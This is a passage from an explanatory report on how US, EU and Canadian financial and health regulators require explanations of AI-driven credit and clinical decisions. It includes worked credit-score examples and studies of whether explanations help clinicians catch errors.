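The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. In the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" and announced that it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require. In an article for lawyers, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how to keep using them in court.

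Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars were not themselves binding and the rule and commentary they interpreted still apply. But applicants lost an explicit warning to lenders that complexity is no excuse, and a federal agency that was inclined to enforce it.

It is unclear whether the Bureau has since changed its position. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated May 5, 2026, in terms close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. This may be a mistake, and a lender would need the Bureau's own text before treating it as new guidance.

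The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none to the notices. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination because of its unequal results.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Seeing all the data would not by itself tell a customer which of, say, two hundred figures led to the refusal.

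### Documenting and validating models

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors set out what they expected of banks' models in a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance describes sound ways to develop, validate, monitor and document models, including those a bank buys from a vendor. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI but not other neural networks.

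SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance mildly favours simpler models. It treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of models that are complex or important to the business. A bank that follows it would therefore have more work for a deep network than for a short scorecard. But the guidance also allows for models whose theory is hard to evaluate, and suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for them. It doesn't specify which measures to use or how accurate they should be.

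The same agencies also rescinded older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). According to KPMG (2026), they planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including the generative and agentic models they had left out of the new guidance.

In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticized a new framework for supervising AI from one of these agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The group objected that the framework doesn't address models that refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. It also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Regulation B already nominally guarantees most applicants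 an explanation, so the group's stronger proposal is independent audits, which could check whether the reasons are true.

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23, published in September 2025. From May 1, 2027, OSFI expects federally regulated institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, review models before use and monitor them afterwards. The guideline explicitly covers machine learning but doesn't restrict institutions to interpretable models.

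Supervisors have expressed a clearer preference for simplicity in the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. In a 2021 discussion paper on machine learning for these models, the European Banking Authority recommended avoiding unnecessary complexity, such as an elaborate method where a simpler one gives similar results. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, warns that post-hoc techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It nevertheless suggests that supervisors may have to accept less explainable models that perform better, as long as banks manage the risks. For capital calculations, it suggests that supervisors could restrict where banks use complex models.

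### The right to an account in the European Union

European law gives more weight to the second duty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also lets a person subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles bind the organisation that controls the data. Unlike a Regulation B notice, the organisation has to provide the Article 15 information only on request.

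Lenders often buy their scores from another company, which could leave nobody clearly responsible for the automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21 on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to do business with the person.

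On February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step is enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

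The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Leave-one-out tests measure something close to this, and a lender can run them on any model. The ruling therefore requires an accurate account but does not restrict which model a lender uses.

SmarterArticles reports several 2026 papers that doubt the value of such explanations. One Polish scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three German researchers argue that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. The German researchers are right about what an attribution measures, and their argument also applies to built-in explanations. A perfectly faithful explanation of a bad credit model accurately describes how it made a bad decision, so the applicant needs other evidence to show that the decision was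 bad.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, is a newer law aimed specifically at lenders. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can request a human review and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic. These rights combine the first two duties, and they apply even if a person makes the final decision.

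The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Two of its articles matter here:

- Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's limits and, where applicable, how to explain its output.
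- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision seriously affects the right to ask the deployer, here the lender, for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

Under the 2024 text, Articles 13 and 86 apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that contains Article 13. For credit scoring, the new date would be December 2, 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of "high-risk." The original date may therefore no longer hold for either article, and lenders can find the current one in the Act's amended text.

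### How close the rules come to requiring interpretable models

| Rule | Duty | Who owes it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Reasons | Creditors | Binding |
| CFPB circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Reasons (interpretation of Regulation B) | Creditors | Never binding, withdrawn |
| Colorado's AI law | Disclosure and correction of data | Banks | Binding from January 2027 |
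| SR 26-2 | Documentation and validation | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Guidance, not enforceable |
| Guideline E-23 | Documentation and validation | Canadian banks and insurers | Guideline, applies from May 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Account of the logic | Controllers of the data | Binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on automated decisions, human review | Controllers of the data | Binding |
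| Consumer Credit Directive | Reasons and account of the logic | Consumer lenders | Binding through national law |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Documentation and interpretable output | Providers | Binding from the Act's application date |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | Deployers | Binding from the Act's application date |

Article 13 comes closest to the fourth duty because it regulates the system's design. But it requires an output that the lender can interpret and use properly, which a provider might achieve with a complex model and a good explanation tool. The withdrawn CFPB circular also came close, because it would have ruled out any model that left the lender unable to state accurate reasons for a decision. But it didn't assume that every complex model fails this test.

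### From contributions to a notice

The linear credit score, 50 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 8 × missed payments, shows how a lender might derive its reasons for refusing credit. The applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments scores 44, which is below the cut-off of 50, so the lender refuses.

The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives for denying credit. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off.

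Suppose that applicants on average have an income of 60, a debt of 15 and one missed payment, while those who just passed average 44, 5 and two:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +20 | +30 | −10 | +22 | −2 |
| Debt | −10 | −15 | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −16 | −8 | −8 | −16 | 0 |

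If the applicant is compared with all applicants, the reasons for denial are income and missed payments, and the applicant's debt is an advantage. If the comparison is only with those who barely passed, the reasons are debt and income. Missed payments are no longer a reason because many borderline applicants in this example have them too, but make up for them with smaller debts.

So the same model, applicant and score can produce two different notices, each using a method that the commentary accepts. The raw contributions would produce a third list, missed payments and debt, because they compare the applicant with someone whose inputs are all zero. The commentary accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, and this list matches neither.

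The comparison with applicants who barely passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply, but neither notice shows how much would have to change. An account of the kind the Court of Justice suggested could add that a debt of 4 instead of 10 would have raised the score to 50, enough for approval.

The same procedure works for a neural additive model, but not directly for an ordinary network, because the points for debt may depend on income. With an ordinary network, the lender has to use a post-hoc method to score each factor. The commentary provides no way to decide whether the results are "substantially similar" to those of a comparison the lender can't make.

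Raw attention weights would be a poor substitute. Take another applicant, with an income of 100, a debt of 40 and two missed payments, who also scores 44. Suppose the lender's network produces the same three contributions through an attention layer:

| Factor | Attention weight | Push at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | +100 | +50 |
| Missed payments | 0.4 | −40 | −16 |
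| Debt | 0.1 | −400 | −40 |

A lender that ranked factors by attention would list income first and debt last, even though the applicant's income was far above both averages and helped the application. Under either of the commentary's methods, debt is the main reason for the refusal. The applicant's score for debt was 25 points below the average for all applicants and 35 points below the average for those who just passed.

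The applicant would be unlikely to spot the mistake. A notice may list "income" without stating whether it was too high or too low, so the applicant would probably assume it was too low and might look for a better-paid job instead of paying off debt. The notice would be even less reliable if an encoder mixed the inputs first.

### Whether lenders should have to use interpretable models

The case for requiring interpretable models in credit starts with Regulation B, which already requires adverse action notices to contain the factors actually scored. In an additive model, the lender can read each factor's points directly. With a post-hoc method, someone first has to show that the points are right, and the lender's own staff are best placed to check. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, quoted by NJTODAY.NEWS, asks "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?" if it can't explain a refusal.

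Such a requirement may also reduce accuracy very little. Credit applications usually contain tables of figures that already have a meaning, unlike pixels, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes in FICO's credit-scoring contest. With a simple model, an outside auditor can also check the reasons for every applicant's decision without special tools.

The argument against requiring readable models is that they don't resolve every legal concern. The worked example of a refusal used the simplest possible model and still produced two different sets of reasons. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, retraining an additive model can also shift the stated reason for a refusal from one to the other. And if some lenders do have more accurate complex models, banning those models would mean refusing some people who would have repaid, and who would benefit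 more from a loan than from a clear explanation of the refusal.

"Interpretable by design" would also be hard to define in a rule. A lender could satisfy a loose definition with an attention layer on top of an opaque network, or with a selector that reads every input but passes on only a few. A strict definition might exclude useful interactions between inputs. A rule that the reasons must be accurate avoids this problem because it applies the same test to every design.

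Accepting post-hoc methods makes sense only if lenders validate the reasons as well as the predictions, because a model can predict repayment well while its explanation tool lists the wrong factors. To check the reasons, a lender could take a sample of refusals, replace each factor in turn with its typical value among applicants who barely passed, and rerun the whole model, including any selector. If replacing a factor missing from the notices repeatedly raises the score more than replacing the listed ones, the notices are leaving out principal reasons. The lender would also have to change some factors together, in case either one alone is enough to keep the score low, and avoid combinations that no real applicant has.

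An additive model is mathematically guaranteed to pass the one-factor version of this test if the lender uses the same comparison for the test and the notice. For any other network, the lender has to measure how often the reasons are wrong, and neither Regulation B nor SR 26-2 sets an acceptable error rate. Until one of them does, the better policy is to let lenders choose any model but require those that choose a complex one to show that it predicts repayment better than a good additive model on their own data, and that the reasons given for its decisions pass the test.

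## What health regulators require

When health regulators ask for transparency, they may want an explanation of a single output, information about the system as a whole, or clinical evidence that it works. Like financial regulators, they don't require models to be interpretable by design. But under one US law, software vendors may avoid federal review altogether if they show clinicians the basis of each recommendation.

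The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### The independent-review test

To qualify for the exemption, software has to meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

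1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis of its recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them.

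The FDA's guidance interprets the law but is not itself binding. The current version, which the FDA lists as final, dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

The first criterion excludes every network that reads scans, even if it also produces a heat map. It also excludes many networks that read hospital records, because the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is a device, while software that interprets daily blood panels to suggest fluids may not be. RETAIN, which averages a patient's visits, could meet this criterion. Networks that read dense measurements from intensive care, like some in the March 2026 study of clinical time series, probably couldn't.

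Software for urgent decisions also fails the FDA's criteria for exemption from device regulation. The FDA reasons that a clinician with little time can't review the basis of a recommendation, and it cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. According to the National Law Review, the early January version of the guidance stopped treating urgency as an automatic failure of the third criterion in most places and made it part of the fourth. A sepsis alarm is still a device under that version, even if it explains its recommendations better.

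The FDA is more lenient about less urgent decisions. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as the software meets the other criteria. For example, this applies to software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

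### Whether an attention map or a feature list would pass

For the fourth criterion, the FDA mostly recommends providing information about the system. The software or its labelling should state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The FDA also recommends providing information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. It adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to that patient, for example how the patient's data matched the criteria in a guideline. These recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary.

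One of the FDA's examples comes close to a verdict on feature lists. A tool reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly labelled its purpose and users. The FDA still classes it as a device, for these reasons:

- It doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record.
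- It doesn't give details of the data used for development and validation, such as breast density and ethnicity.
- It doesn't help clinicians understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A list of influential inputs would answer only the last objection. So a feature list may help a tool pass, but it isn't enough.

An attention map over the words of the mammography report would be a weaker answer, because attention weights don't show whether a word counted for or against the result, and each weight may apply to a vector that mixes several words. A list of a gated network's selected inputs could leave out something the selector relied on, like troponin in the chest-pain example. The FDA expects the inputs behind a recommendation not to "omit material information", which suggests that the developer should also disclose what the selector reads. An additive model meets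 the test most easily, because each term shows how much one value changed the score.

The guidance gives no method for checking that the listed variables are the right ones. It says some developers may need usability testing, but clinicians can find a list clear and useful even if it is wrong. The wording of the law supports a stricter standard, because no one can review the real basis of a recommendation using a list that names the wrong variables.

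This gap matters because the FDA does not review software that qualifies for the exemption, so it checks neither the software's accuracy nor its stated reasons. Software that does not qualify can still be marketed, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

### What the FDA asks of devices

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of voluntary principles. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", so an explanation of each output is welcome but optional. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA similarly recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data and its performance in different groups of patients. The guidance includes a sample model card, a short summary of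 these facts.

To sell a device, the manufacturer mainly has to provide evidence of safety and performance. Most AI devices enter the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't always require a new clinical study.

The public often sees little of this evidence. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined public documents for 692 devices. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, and 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale and found an average of 3.3. Manufacturers also give the FDA material that the public summaries omit, so these figures cover only what a hospital can read. Both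 studies looked at information about the system as a whole, so they don't show how many devices explain individual outputs.

The FDA hasn't settled its approach to generative AI. Its discussion paper, announced on August 18, creates no duties but asks for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper.

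### Certification of health records software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a separate federal programme that certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC added disclosure rules for predictive tools in a 2024 regulation called HTI-1.

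Since January 2025, certified software that offers a tool such as a readmission score has had to provide 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these attributes, including the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users must be able to find a plain-language version on screen or through a link. The attributes describe the tool as a whole, so they are the same for every patient and don't explain any one patient's score.

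These requirements are still in force in early December 2026 but will end in about three weeks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposed version would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version removes 14, but it still drops the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

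Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the model card requirement: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. That reply is persuasive, because a hospital committee may need a card to decide whether a tool suits its patients even if doctors ignore it.

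Hospitals can now ask for the same information in their contracts. Vendors that claim the FDA exemption also have a reason to keep providing some of it, because the exemption's fourth criterion covers intended use, training data and validation. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA device review. Nonalgorithmic describes the federal rule against discrimination as the only federal minimum standard left for those tools.

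### The European route

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and show that the software performs reliably. For most such software, an independent organization called a notified body checks the evidence. The regulation also requires instructions that cover the software's purpose and limits, but it has no general requirement to explain individual outputs.

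The AI Act sets further requirements for devices that contain AI and need a notified body's approval, which it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires interpretable output and instructions, and Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret its output correctly. A hospital could reasonably read the two articles as requiring some help with individual cases, but neither specifies an attribution, and a well-calibrated probability with clear instructions might be enough.

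Patients gain less from the Act than borrowers do, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes credit scoring and emergency patient triage but not most medical devices, which are high-risk because of device law.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission has proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Under either date, the rules don't yet bind manufacturers.

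| Rule | Explanation of single outputs | Information about the system | Clinical evidence | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-review test | Yes, to qualify for the exemption | Yes | Validation results shown to users, no FDA review | Law binding, guidance not |
| FDA transparency principles | Optional | Yes | Performance information | Voluntary |
| FDA device review | Not generally | Yes | Yes, but not always a new clinical study | Binding |
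| HTI-1 source attributes | No | Yes | Information on validation, no minimum standard | In force until December 28 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that users can interpret | Yes | Accuracy information | Not yet applicable to devices |

### Whether medicine should demand explanations

These rules mostly put performance ahead of explanation, and London (2019) defends that priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century and lithium for decades without knowing how either drug worked, because they trusted the results. London argues that doctors can trust an opaque model on the same grounds if careful tests show that it is reliable for a defined task. Demanding an explanation could mean accepting a less accurate model that misses more diagnoses.

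The comparison with drugs has a limit. A doctor who prescribes lithium can watch how the patient responds and change the dose, but if a network wrongly rules out a cancer, the patient may show no sign of the mistake for months.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that explanations would catch such a mistake. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the texture of the tissue, the shape of the heart's border or an artefact of the image mattered. Clinicians tend to assume it was the sign they would have looked for, so the map can strengthen their trust in a wrong answer. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, though they still see a use for explanations when developers and auditors examine a model.

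The case for explanations starts with the individual patient, because if a network is right for 95 of every 100 patients, validation doesn't identify the other five. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that an explanation can help resolve a disagreement between a clinician and a system, whichever is wrong. The independent-review test is based on a similar idea.

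*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a well-known case that partly supports each side. A model trained on pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Any doctor who saw asthma listed as a protective factor would have been suspicious. But researchers found the problem by reading the model's rules before anyone used it on patients, the kind of audit that Ghassemi and colleagues support. The researchers then rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

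### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

Experiments can help settle this dispute. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

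Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from the ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The maps therefore reduced the loss by about two points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining a simulated AI's advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One highlighted a region of the image, and the other showed similar images from past cases.

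| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with highlighted region | Physicians' accuracy with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The highlighted region made physicians more likely to follow good advice but did not protect them from bad advice. On these figures, it would produce more correct diagnoses whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, because it raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 when the advice was wrong. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy by making clinicians more likely to agree with the AI, without helping them catch its errors. The study had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

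A newer study found a similar pattern with explanations built into the model. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions. Adding explanations that compared the image with stored examples reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop wasn't statistically significant. Some participants did worse with the explanations than without them.

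Nonalgorithmic reports that in the US Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. These results show that human review can change many decisions, but they don't isolate the effect of explanations. Not every change was a correction, since a system may leave doubtful requests for people to decide.

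The experiments weaken the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. But the experiments all used images, which the independent-review test excludes, and a doctor may find it easier to question "asthma: lower risk" than a bright patch on a lung. Vendors that claim the exemption could test this by including some wrong recommendations in usability tests and comparing how often clinicians reject them with and without the list of key variables. They would also need to rerun the software with those variables changed to check that the list is right.
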